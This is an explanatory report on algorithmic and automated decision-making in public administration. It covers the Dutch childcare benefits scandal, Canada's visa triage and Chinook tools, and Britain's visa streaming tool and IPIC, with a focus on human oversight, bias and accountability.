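Families in debt could normally ask for a personal payment plan based on what they could afford. The instalments ended after two years, although the tax office could still deduct the remaining debt from benefits and tax refunds for another three. The tax office refused such a plan if it thought the debt was due to malice or gross negligence. The family in the example would then have had to pay €400 a month for 24 months or risk losing its car or home.

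Officials applied this label freely. The Childcare Allowance Parliamentary Inquiry Committee reports that they used it against 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, and rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal plans because of it. Often no second official was involved. A common reason for the label was that a parent had reported the end of childcare late. The government later checked a random sample and judged 94% of the labels unjustified by its current criteria, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parents what it was.

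Amnesty International says that parents labelled as fraudsters who owed more than €3,000 received the additional label by default. The committee had a February 2016 memo that proposed doing this to clear a backlog of 7,000 requests, but it did not know whether the tax office had carried out the proposal.

### Why the courts agreed

The law did not clearly require the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the department asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cut benefits to zero for parents who had not paid their personal contribution. He replied that it could set a lower amount instead and should judge each case on its merits, but he also called the strict reading "arguable". The department chose the strict reading because it believed these parents were committing fraud. It then defended that choice in court to obtain a precedent.

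The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the strict reading of the law. The legislation gave judges little basis for leniency. In 2004 the Council's advisory department had recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the tax office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, essentially because exceptions would disrupt a system meant to run mechanically. Michiel van Nispen (2024), the MP who chaired a later inquiry, also blamed parliament for leaving the meaning of Article 26 unclear. The strict reading rested partly on that article, which deals with repayment.

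The judges held that they did not have to test the rule for proportionality. A parent could therefore prove that a €100 shortfall was an innocent mistake and still lose the case. The department later applied the rule to administrative errors, and the courts accepted that too.

Each ruling made it harder to change course. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, then the junior finance minister, wanted parents who had used a childcare provider called De Appelbloesem to pay only their missing contributions. On 19 December the Council upheld full recovery, the strictest option, as the department had asked it to. Weekers's officials then cited the ruling and told him that there was no other legal option, and he gave way.

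Officials could still have asked for a change in the law. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want to amend the law. Nobody proposed a specific amendment to that ministry's minister. A caseworker who wanted to reclaim only €96 from the family in the example would have gone against the department's policy and the country's highest administrative court.

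The Council abandoned the strict reading on 23 October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate recovery that December. The department can still reduce a benefit to zero. A 2022 government letter from the Directie Strategie, Recht & Beleid reports 4,500 such decisions for 2020, but in those cases the department could not establish that the family had used any childcare.

### Suspecting whole groups

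Some caseworkers assumed from the start that the parents were guilty. In 2013 the press revealed that a criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names. Weekers and senior managers told the department's staff in person that they had to fight fraud harder. That summer the tax office set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that looked for the organisers of large-scale fraud.

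The team acted on tips from the police, municipal health inspectors and other parts of the tax office. It did not use the risk model to choose its cases, though it sometimes looked up the scores of parents who were already under suspicion. If the department suspected a childcare provider, it could stop the benefits of every parent who used that provider before assessing their individual cases. Managers spoke of an 80/20 approach, which assumed that 80% of the parents were in the wrong. Nobody had data to support that figure.

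The team's weekly reports show that caseworkers thought the parents were unlikely to have acted in good faith or to be able to show that their papers were in order. In the CAF 11 investigation, the authorities found no evidence of fraud at the provider, but the department pursued the parents anyway. Parents could object, but the department took far too long to respond, and the people who handled objections were not independent of the official who made the first decision.

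Another project aimed to drive bad childminding agencies out of business by stopping benefits for parents whose records contained errors. The plan called them "parents committing fraud", even though it also noted that most agencies had inaccurate contracts or timesheets.

The department received €25 million for extra checks and, until 2019, had to recover that sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. This added to the pressure because managers had a financial reason to want checks to find errors, and a caseworker who cleared a family contributed nothing to the target.

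There were objections inside the department. In March 2017 its technical coordinator wrote a memo telling management that the department had made errors in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. Management did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in the autumn of 2020. Because its remit excluded lower-ranking officials, the committee did not establish how many caseworkers had doubts.

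### Did overlapping controls cause the harm?

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) looks for the cause in how the parts of the tax office worked together. It uses systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that examines how several factors in a system combine to cause harm.

The first finding concerns overlapping controls, where several parts of an organisation perform the same function. Several divisions could add and update fraud signals in a central database, and each followed its own standards. A caseworker who found a signal could not tell who had recorded it, who had changed it or whether anyone had acted on it. As the divisions' procedures diverged, the data became less reliable, and so did decisions based on it.

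The tax office kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, which created a feedback loop. Once someone was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about that person and sent it to a caseworker. The extra checks gave caseworkers more chances to find an error, or to mistake something for one. Until 2019 the tax office also used data from the list to train and test the models, so earlier suspicions shaped later ones. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

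Some caseworkers had the authority to decide but did not know that their information was wrong. For example, one group of officials used a tick box labelled "1x1" to mark cases that needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed about its meaning and thought it marked proven fraud, so they refused personal payment plans to people whose cases were marked.

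*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of the parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, supports part of this account. The committee found that the government had made the consequences for people worse by sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores. But it mostly blamed parliament for passing poor laws, the agencies that carried them out for acting unlawfully, and the courts for failing to protect people. It also found that the laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes, and that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for the tough policy.

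The case of the family that was €100 short shows how the two explanations differ. If the tax office had kept a single, well-run database, removed the feedback loop and explained the tick box to everyone, the family would still have owed €9,600. If the office had kept those faults but recovered money proportionately, the family would have owed €96, though it might still have faced years of extra checks and a false accusation of gross negligence. The safety analysis therefore helps to explain who came under suspicion and why the suspicion lasted, but the size of the debts came from how officials and judges read the law.

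Officials misreading a colleague's tick box can explain only some of the refused payment plans. The 2020 inquiry also found many labels that officials had applied without evidence or a recorded reason.

Enbergs and colleagues analysed only core processes inside the tax administration. The same method could be extended to ministries and courts, where the trouble was often a gap between controls. The social affairs ministry set the policy and the finance ministry carried it out, and each could treat the repayment rule as the other's to change.

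The 2024 committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place. It recommended a right to personal contact with the government, easier access to legal aid and penalties that take account of individual circumstances. It also wanted to move the Council of State's judges into the ordinary judiciary and to abolish the benefits system.

### Compensation in 2026

By Christmas 2019 the government had compensated 280 of the 287 parents in CAF 11. A year later it promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. It initially expected several thousand victims, but 44,000 people had received compensation by June 2026, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

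The article summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which spoke to seven people close to the compensation scheme and saw internal emails and memos. NRC's sources said that at least 20,000 of the recipients had not been victims. At €30,000 or more each, those payments would come to at least €600 million.

The dispute is about "stop letters", which gave parents a chance to respond before the tax office stopped their benefit. The government treated parents as victims if their benefit had been stopped without one. Records existed of who had received a letter, but according to the sources, the responsible ministers would not let the officials who assessed claims use them. Like the caseworkers before them, those officials had to decide without evidence that could have changed the result, though this time the error favoured the parent. Earlier in 2026 government auditors concluded that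 there was no doubt about the accuracy of the records.

Parents who received a stop letter had an opportunity to reply, but some may still have suffered because the department read their reply unfairly or the debt was disproportionate. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny NRC's findings. It said that officials had widely assumed the records were incomplete and that the government had decided to believe parents who said they had received no letter. It also said it could not determine how many payments were wrong without reassessing every file.

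## Who decides a Canadian visa application that software has sorted?

An officer makes the final decision on every Canadian visitor visa application, and only an officer can refuse one. But before the officer opens a routine application, software has usually settled the question that requires the most judgement. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses its model to find applications that an officer would almost certainly approve, whereas the Dutch tax office used its model to find those most likely to be wrong.

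### Eligibility and admissibility

A visitor visa depends on two assessments, eligibility and admissibility. Applicants are eligible if they meet the programme's requirements, such as holding a passport and satisfying the officer that they will leave Canada when their permitted stay ends. They are admissible if nothing, such as a criminal record or a security concern, bars them from the country.

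Officers infer whether an applicant will go home from things like savings and family ties, because no document proves it. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared IRCC's account of its visitor visa software with applicants' discussions on Reddit. One user described a friend who needed a visa only to change planes in Canada, during a layover of about four hours, and who reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The officer refused the application on the grounds that the friend's finances were insufficient and that he had not established that he would leave. The post gives only the applicant's side, but a refusal like this rests on judgement, which IRCC's software has to predict from past files.

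### How past decisions become rules

IRCC uses two sets of rules for visitor visas, and officers write the first set. The department's Beijing office drew up the original ones, in use since April 2018, from statistics, industry trends and historical data, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of internal government records by the immigration firm Meurrens Law. Bellissimo Law Group, another immigration firm, explained in a brief to Parliament that the first set removes complex cases before the second set applies.

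Software derives the second set from officers' past decisions. It starts with old applications and their outcomes (three years' worth for China) and looks for a fact that separates approvals from refusals, such as whether the applicant has visited Canada before. It splits the applications on that fact, then splits each group on another, and continues until further splits no longer help. The result is a decision tree. Each final group, or leaf, contains past applications that share a combination of facts, and a new application can match only one leaf.

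Suppose officers approved 1,984 of the 2,000 past applications in one leaf, or 99.2%. In *Fair Process*, the immigration lawyer Wei William Tao (2025) reports that IRCC's threshold for its simplest tier is a 99% approval rate, so a new application with the same facts would pass on eligibility. If officers approved 450 of the 500 applications in another leaf, or 90%, a new application that matches that leaf would go to an officer.

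IRCC keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud. It has given one example of a simple file, an application from someone it approved to visit Canada in the previous ten years. Internal records cited by Tao show that the model for China had five rules for recognising the simplest files, known as Tier 1, and 159 for dividing the rest between Tiers 2 and 3.

Once staff have approved the rules, the system applies them mechanically and cannot create new ones. IRCC can therefore call its tools "primarily rules-based" even though machine learning produced many of the rules. The department has extended the approach to other visas and to permanent residence, and by its own count the tools have now assessed more than 7 million applications.

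Petra Molnar, of York University's Refugee Law Lab, told Daily Hive that relying on past decisions can perpetuate bias. There is some basis for her concern. New Canadian Media reported that in 2022 a parliamentary committee examined low approval rates for study permits among French-speaking Africans and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Study permits are a separate programme from visas, but officers of the same department decide both.

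In a system that can only approve, this kind of bias would leave some applicants without a benefit. If officers had refused too many honest applicants from one country, few leaves containing those applicants would reach 99%, and later honest applicants from that country would rarely get an automatic pass. IRCC's reviewers can strike out an unfair rule but will find it harder to notice when a set of individually reasonable rules leaves one group out.

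### The fast lane and everyone else

When a file matches a Tier 1 rule, the software marks the applicant as eligible. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision, and can overturn the software's finding on eligibility. For files in Tiers 2 and 3, officers assess both eligibility and admissibility. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system can make eligibility assessments of simple files 87% faster.

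The department's main safeguard, that no tool may refuse an application or recommend refusing one, does protect applicants. Under Robodebt, people who did not respond to the automated process ended up with a debt. A Canadian applicant who matches no fast-lane rule instead gets an officer's full assessment, as everyone did before 2018. If the software passes someone by mistake, the applicant benefits.

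Applicants may still be at a disadvantage if the software doesn't fast-track their files. Tao points out that the software has already dealt with eligibility in the simplest files, so an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the file belongs to Tier 2 or 3. This matters because the tiers reflect past refusals as well as complexity. In the China model, IRCC built Tier 3 around a refusal rate of 40%.

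Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that officers become more prone to automation bias once a file is flagged as high-risk, and look for reasons to refuse it. She pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. There is little direct evidence of the effect. In thousands of cases, she had seen officers mention risk indicators in their notes only a handful of times, which could mean that flags are rare or that officers seldom write them down.

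IRCC replies that it trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. According to its impact assessment, officers see neither the sorting rules nor the software's analysis of a file. The department also says officers approve most of the non-routine files from a similar tool for visitor records, which let people already in Canada stay longer.

As a further check, IRCC has officers fully review about 10% of the files that qualify for an automatic pass, according to Tao. This tests whether officers agree with the software. It also means an officer can't be certain why a file has arrived. The British DWP creates similar uncertainty by mixing random low-risk requests for benefit advances with those its model has flagged.

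But mixing the files does little to hide how the software sorted them. If 400 out of 1,000 applications qualify for the fast lane, officers receive 40 of those along with the other 600. Only 40 of their 640 files, about 6%, qualified, so an officer who assumes that a file did not qualify will be right about 94% of the time.

The same sample could help test the objection. Officers approved about 99% of past files like these, so if they now refuse noticeably more of them, either the rules are out of date or the manual queue is making officers stricter. IRCC says it routinely checks that the software's results are consistent with full human review, but Das and colleagues found that many of the documents behind its assessment are not public. The sample contains nobody from Tiers 2 and 3, so it cannot be used to check whether officers wrongly refuse applicants in those tiers.

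Data scientists from Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, raised a related problem with a tool for International Experience Canada, a work permit programme for people from partner countries. The tool uses only rules that people wrote. In IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, the data scientists had no significant concerns about using it, but warned that officers might check admissibility less strictly if they knew the tool had already found someone eligible.

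IRCC responded by choosing random files for full manual assessment twice a week and by leaving the sorting rules out of the officers' manual. It expected these steps to also reduce the risk of higher refusal rates among applicants the tool had not passed. But an officer who doesn't know the rules can still tell which group the tool put a file in.

### The impact assessment and the peer review

IRCC rated the visitor visa tool at level 2 out of 4 in its algorithmic impact assessment, which means a moderate and reversible impact. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine require a written explanation. IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only sorts files and approves eligibility.

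That answer concerns the software's role more than what applicants stand to lose. IRCC judged that visitor visa applicants were not particularly vulnerable. Tao objects that some want to see family and others need to reach Canada to claim asylum. Das and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wanted her parents with her for the birth of her child in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and a visa the following year would not have undone the harm of missing the birth.

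The National Research Council, a federal research agency, reviewed the modelling in 2018. Its reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and endorsed retraining the model every three months. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain.

The reviewers also looked at how the developers had handled the small share of refusals in the data. If officers approve 90% of applications, a model that always predicts approval is right 90% of the time but never identifies a refusal. Developers can correct for this by leaving many approvals out of the training data, a technique called under-sampling.

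The review is now badly out of date. It predates the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making of 2019, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The reviewers also cannot have examined the third model, which IRCC introduced more than three years later and which now sorts applications from every country except China and India. They concentrated on the modelling, not on how officers behave when they receive the sorted files.

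### What auditors found about the spousal tool

The best independent evidence concerns a different tool. Since April 2021, IRCC has used software to assess the eligibility of couples in Canada when one partner sponsors the other for permanent residence. The tool passes couples who meet set criteria and sends the others to officers for manual assessment. In both groups, an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined how this worked in 2022 but did not cover visitor visas.

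Before the launch, IRCC assessed the tool as the directive required, obtained a peer review, analysed the effects on different groups, and planned checks that the tool gave the same result as an officer. The department did not expect the sorting to affect anyone disproportionately, as long as it moved enough staff to the manual files to keep waiting times roughly equal. After the launch, it did not monitor whether the tool was shortening waits for everyone.

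Applications that passed automatically took 7.7 months on average, while those that officers assessed by hand took 9.5. IRCC knew that the manual files were falling behind as it tried to meet higher admission targets, but it had no plan to narrow the gap. The tool sent almost all applications from Haitian citizens to manual processing, and those applicants waited twice as long for a final decision. People from India and South Korea received automatic passes more often and had shorter waits than average.

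Difficult files would probably have taken longer anyway, so the gap of 1.8 months doesn't measure the tool's effect. The auditors acknowledged that conditions in some countries may make applications more complex, but IRCC had not examined how much of the delay this explained. IRCC could test this by sending a random share of the routine files to officers and comparing the waiting times for those files with the times for similar files that passed automatically. Both groups would be equally simple, so any difference would come from the manual queue.

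IRCC agreed to monitor the effects and move staff where they were needed. It did not expect waiting times to become equal, because manual cases tend to need more documents and more checks with other agencies. This extra work justifies a longer review, but not letting manual files fall behind because easier ones help the department meet a target.

In December 2023 the auditors told Parliament that IRCC had complied with the requirements, and praised its quality management of the tool. But only applicants who met the tool's criteria had their applications processed faster, according to openparliament.ca (2023). IRCC has since extended automated eligibility checks to spouses abroad. In November 2025 it published an assessment of a similar model for study permit extensions, according to the Open Government Portal. New Canadian Media reported in 2026 that no comparable independent review had tested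 whether the newer triage system produces uneven outcomes.

### Chinook, fraud patterns and travel authorizations

Public debate often confuses the triage tools with other software that IRCC uses.

| Tool | What the software does | What is left to officers |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa and spousal triage | Sorts files and passes routine ones on eligibility | Eligibility in the other files, admissibility, and the final decision |
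| Electronic travel authorizations and emergency travel for Ukrainians | Approves some applications outright | Applications that the software does not approve |
| Chinook | Displays information from many applications in a spreadsheet | The whole decision |
| Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | Finds patterns in past cases of confirmed misuse | Checking suspicious files and deciding the applications |

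Most travellers who do not need a visa must obtain an electronic travel authorization before they fly to Canada. IRCC lets software issue some of these outright, under rules that officers wrote, and it also let software approve some applications for emergency travel from Ukrainians after Russia's invasion. The promise that an officer makes the final decision therefore covers visitor visas but not every permission to travel.

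Chinook, which IRCC introduced in 2018, extracts information from application forms and displays it for many applicants on one screen. Officers can add indicators that warn of a trend, or keywords that mark an urgent trip, such as one for a wedding. Chinook also offers standard wording for refusals. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) reports an efficiency gain of 18% to 30%, based on a sample of overseas offices in 2020. The department says Chinook contains no artificial intelligence, makes no recommendations and does not lead to less thorough reviews.

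A spreadsheet can still affect a decision if it encourages an officer to read a row of data instead of the documents. IRCC appears to recognise this. According to an affidavit quoted by Meurrens Law, officers who open Chinook see a reminder that it doesn't replace reading the documents and that they should write their own note if the standard wording doesn't fit their reasons. Tao found that the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the directive, had told IRCC that risk flags in Chinook might count as automated decision-making. IRCC expected to finish an impact assessment of Chinook in autumn 2023, but its public list of tools still shows the assessment as in progress.

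The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool is closer to the Dutch model because it looks for attempts to misuse the system. It uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed such an attempt, for instance with forged documents. IRCC then selects new applications that fit these patterns for further verification. To stop officers from refusing people just because software flagged them, the department uses what it calls a two-step "human-in-the-loop" process and does not give the tool's output directly to the officers who decide. Its note does not explain the two steps, but presumably staff in a risk assessment unit first check the pattern or the file, and an officer then decides the application.

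This separation is sensible, but it shows that the rule against automated refusals has a limit. Although the tool makes no recommendations, it influences whose documents IRCC verifies. If two applicants submit equally weak bank statements and the department checks only one applicant's, only that applicant is likely to be refused.

### The Adé refusal and generative AI

The rule also fails to cover software that gives an officer a false fact. In March 2026 the Toronto Star reported that IRCC had refused Kémy Adé's application for permanent residence. According to the refusal letter, an officer had verified content produced by generative AI, but the job duties cited in the letter were not hers. New Canadian Media later summarised the report as a case of an AI-assisted review fabricating details of an applicant's work.

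A month earlier, IRCC had told its minister in a briefing note that it did not allow generative AI tools "in support of decision-making on client applications". The same note lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the department's uses of the technology. IRCC also told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when they decide an application.

These statements are hard to reconcile with Adé's letter unless summarising someone's work history does not count as supporting the decision. The DWP draws a similarly fine distinction when it says its machine learning does not refer claims directly for fraud investigation. If an officer refuses someone because of her job duties, the description of those duties has influenced the decision.

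In its 2026 *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, IRCC promises that staff will check AI-generated information against reliable sources and label it as AI output. The letter did disclose the use of AI, which most applicants could not discover on their own. But the check failed, because an officer who compared the cited duties with her application should have seen that they did not match. If the officer had the file and the power to correct the text, the most likely explanations are a lack of time or automation bias. New Canadian Media does not report whether IRCC later reopened the application.

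The strategy also rules out fully autonomous AI and any AI agent that could refuse an application. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and can take actions. A supervised system that only gathered facts and drafted summaries would comply. Adé's case suggests that such a system could still cause a wrongful refusal if the officer doesn't check its work properly.

Adé's case alone cannot show whether generative AI makes refusals less accurate, because officers can also get facts wrong without it. To find out, IRCC would have to compare how often refusals contain factual errors with and without generative AI.

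### How the Federal Court has responded

Someone who thinks a refusal is wrong can ask IRCC to reconsider or apply to the Federal Court for judicial review. The judge decides whether the officer's decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, not whether the applicant should get a visa. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in Vavilov, a reasonable decision must be transparent, intelligible and responsive to the evidence.

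The best-known ruling on automation is Haghshenas. Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, challenged the refusal of his work permit, and his lawyer argued that the use of Chinook had made the decision unreasonable and unfair. Justice Henry Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but held that the court should look at the record and the decision itself. To do otherwise, he wrote, "would elevate process over substance". The case was a poor one for settling the question because Tao found it uncertain whether the officer had used Chinook, and IRCC denies that Chinook contains any artificial intelligence.

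The same lawyer made nearly identical arguments in several other cases, and most of the judges followed Brown. In Jamali, Justice Little called it speculative to claim that Chinook lacked human input and effective oversight. In Luk, a 2024 case, Justice Aylen held that using algorithms or artificial intelligence to process applications does not in itself breach procedural fairness, according to Meurrens Law.

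IRCC cites Haghshenas as confirmation that an officer's use of Chinook is "irrelevant". The later rulings are less sweeping. Justice Little objected to the lack of evidence, and a practice that is not unfair in itself could still be unfair in a particular case, for example if an applicant proved that an officer had read only the spreadsheet.

Applicants can rarely prove that triage influenced an officer's decision. IRCC deletes Chinook's spreadsheets every day and blacks out triage details in the records it releases. The courts also presume that an officer has considered all the relevant material. Applicants' losses in court are therefore weak evidence that triage has no effect on officers.

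The court's focus on the written decision works well when the error is visible there. A judge could overturn a refusal like Adé's because the false job duties don't match her application, without establishing which software wrote them. This focus helps less when a refusal uses standard wording, because the applicant may not learn which facts the officer relied on. On 30 July 2025, IRCC began a pilot that attaches the officer's final notes to refusal letters. The notes should make factual mistakes easier to find, but they do not disclose whether the officer used Chinook.

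## Do immigration officers in Britain and the United States overrule their software?

British visa officers often granted visas to people their software had rated high-risk, but American immigration officers almost never released someone when their software recommended detention. In both countries supervisors could block an officer who went against the software, so the difference probably came more from what supervisors would accept than from the software.

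### How nationality entered the British ratings

Canada's triage software can only pass visitor visa applicants or leave them to an officer, but Britain's could also mark them as a risk. From 2015 until August 2020 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated each visa application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. An assistant entered the applicant's details into a database, which scored factors such as nationality, age, occupation, travel history and reason for travel. An entry clearance officer then decided whether to grant the visa. Bolt (2020), then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, described the process in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*.

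The rating drew on a list of nationalities that ministers had authorised. In its response to Bolt, the Home Office (2020) said that it could lawfully give applicants of these nationalities extra scrutiny, and that the tool combined the list with other criteria. Nationality may have counted twice. The tool also used enforcement data from the previous 12 months on what the department called "immigration harm" by particular groups of applicants, and those groups presumably included nationalities.

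The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, challenged the tool in court with Foxglove's help. They argued that it created a feedback loop. As the BBC described it, the Home Office used visa decision rates to choose its list of suspect nationalities, and the tool then red-flagged applications from those nationalities. Officers were less likely to approve flagged applications, and the resulting refusals kept the same nationalities on the list.

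This can happen even if officers never refuse anyone wrongly. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 applications from each contain a false statement. Officers check the first country's applications lightly and catch 40 of the false ones. The second country is on the list, so they check its applications closely and catch 80. The refusal rates are 4% and 8%, so the listed country looks twice as dishonest, although the two are identical. Next year, those rates will seem to justify the closer checks. If suspicion also leads officers to refuse some honest applicants, the gap will widen. The Home Office could have tested for this by checking a random sample of applications from both countries in the same way.

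Some evidence suggests that refusals fed into the ratings. Bolt found that the department's internal guidance on streaming listed "previous refusals" and "issue rates" (the shares of applications that officers granted) among the standard components. But the guidance he described does not show how much weight they carried, and the Home Office kept the details of its method secret.

### What officers did with the ratings

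In August 2019, Home Office staff told Bolt that officers were granting 99.5% of African visitor visa applications rated green and 55% of those rated red. An internal review of Indian applications a year earlier found that officers had granted 88% of those rated amber and 65% of those rated red. Officers therefore did not treat a red rating as an instruction to refuse. Bolt watched one officer grant two linked red applications after satisfying himself about the applicants' income, work and reason for travelling.

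Officers still refused 45% of African applications rated red, against 0.5% of those rated green. A wide gap could appear because the ratings were accurate, even if officers never saw them, or because officers trusted inaccurate ratings. The Home Office could have tested which explanation was right by hiding the rating from officers in a random set of cases, much as the DWP hides its risk scores.

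Officers could follow the rating without a manager's approval, but they needed approval to grant a red application, or to refuse a green one unless further checks or adverse information had given a reason. They could ask orally, so each request probably took little time, but they were also expected to handle a certain number of cases each day. An honest applicant with a red rating therefore depended on an officer willing to ask and a manager willing to agree.

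The managers were also short of time. At the Croydon office in the summer of 2018, eight of them had to review the work of 45 decision-makers and could do only "light-touch" checks.

Bolt was confident that officers assessed red applications individually, but he was less sure that they considered each green one on its merits, because nearly all of those succeeded. The department's guidance warned against setting an expected grant rate for each colour, because that could lead to unconscious bias, but it also told managers that refusals of green cases "should be minimal". New officers in Croydon started with green applications, so they presumably learned early on that these should be approved.

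Inspectors heard concerns at all four offices they visited that staff relied too much on the tool and were losing their skill at assessing risk. High staff turnover made this worse. Careless approval of green applications mainly put the British government at risk, since the likely mistake was granting a visa to someone who should not have received one. The loss of skill could also hurt applicants, because officers needed good judgement to recognise a sound application with a red rating.

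### The Home Office's defence and the end of the tool

Bolt recommended that the Home Office publish a plain explanation of the tool and set up auditable checks of decisions in all three colours. The Home Office formally accepted this, but it pointed to an explanation that a minister had given Parliament in 2019 and refused to publish more. Its response did not describe any new checks.

The department justified its secrecy by saying that people could use the details to manipulate the system and that publishing the list of nationalities would damage relations with other governments. The risk of manipulation is a fair reason for hiding how the tool scored a job or a travel history, which applicants can lie about, but a weak reason for hiding the list, because few people can change their nationality to get a better rating. The diplomatic reason is more plausible, but it has nothing to do with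 whether the list was accurate or fair.

JCWI argued that the tool discriminated directly on grounds of race, and that the feedback loop made it irrational. According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), an account by the charity's barristers, JCWI also said the ratings encouraged confirmation bias, in which officials look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Government lawyers replied on 3 August 2020 that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reported. The suspension took effect four days later, before the hearing, so no court decided whether the tool was lawful.

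ICIBI, the inspectorate Bolt had led, returned to the subject in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, which covers December 2022 to January 2023. By then the Home Office was using an interim system, the Complexity Application Routing Solution, to direct visitor visa applications to staff.

### Accepting and rejecting IPIC's recommendations

For people already in the immigration system, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). It applies fixed rules to a large pool of records and gives staff a prioritised list of cases that may need action. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

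The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain, examined the IPIC tool after someone complained that the Home Office had withheld information about it. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's statements that IPIC is not trained on data, and that the department encourages staff to reject recommendations they think are inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections.

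Caseworkers have to explain why they reject a software recommendation but not why they accept one, according to internal documents that the campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining and analysed in *Automating the hostile environment*. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International fears that officials with targets and backlogs will rubber-stamp the recommendations because that is less work.

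The required explanation is better evidence for this concern than the different periods for changing a decision. The longer period for changing a rejection makes it easier to switch to accepting later, but the shorter period for changing an acceptance could also make a careful caseworker think harder before accepting. The Home Office adds that an acceptance does not trigger any action by itself, because the caseworker must still enter the action in the main casework system. Accepting may therefore mean more work overall, which would matter much more to a caseworker who only wants to clear the list than to one who is judged on how many cases move forward.

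Explanations are useful because they could help the people who write the rules find where those rules go wrong. The department could keep this benefit without favouring acceptance by asking caseworkers for a short reason whether they accept or overrule a recommendation. A caseworker who accepts one might have to name the document that supports it.

Privacy International and the Home Office also disagree about what the tool is for. Training materials refer to recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets European citizens stay in Britain if they lived there before Brexit. The Home Office says IPIC never recommends whether to grant an application or bail, and only suggests which case a caseworker should progress. The ICO read the withheld material and accepted this. Both descriptions can be accurate if the tool selects a person's bail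 conditions for review without proposing new ones.

Even so, someone at the top of the list may face removal sooner, and errors in the records can put the wrong person there. Privacy International notes that the Home Office has listed people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status in thousands of cases. A caseworker who checks the recommendation only against the same faulty record will find no discrepancy.

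The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its rules once a year. This check could reveal a badly written rule or poor data, but it would reveal little about automation bias unless someone also reopened accepted cases to see whether the caseworker should have rejected them.

The tool drew further criticism in October 2026. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, lists IPIC among the AI tools that the Home Office operates in "near-total secrecy". The department would dispute the term "AI", since it describes IPIC as a set of rules with no training. Labour MP Bell Ribeiro-Addy, who wrote one of the report's forewords, complained that the Home Office was reluctant to publish documents on how it uses AI in asylum cases, according to Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’*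 (2026).

In 2024 the Home Office defended withholding details of how it prioritised cases, telling the ICO that people who knew them could keep their own cases at the bottom of the list. The ICO agreed that this was likely enough to justify withholding the details. The argument does not apply to a count of how many recommendations caseworkers reject. Publishing that count would help nobody evade enforcement, and it would give outsiders a first indication of whether the review is nominal.

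### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office ran two small pilots of AI in asylum decisions. One tool summarised asylum interview transcripts, and the other searched and summarised policy information about the countries people had fled, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, a legal information service. In its evaluation, the department reported that 9% of the interview summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and that it had removed them from the trial. Some of those summaries may have been accurate and only lacked references, so the share with factual errors could be lower.

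Removing the faulty summaries was right for the applicants. But if staff removed them before caseworkers used them, the pilot cannot show whether caseworkers would notice such mistakes in ordinary work.

A caseworker cannot override a summary in the usual sense, because it makes no recommendation. She can find omissions and invented details only by reading the transcript, which takes up the time the tool is meant to save. Suppose an applicant says in her interview that the police detained her twice, but the summary mentions only one detention. If the applicant later refers to the second, a caseworker who has read only the summary may think she has changed her story.

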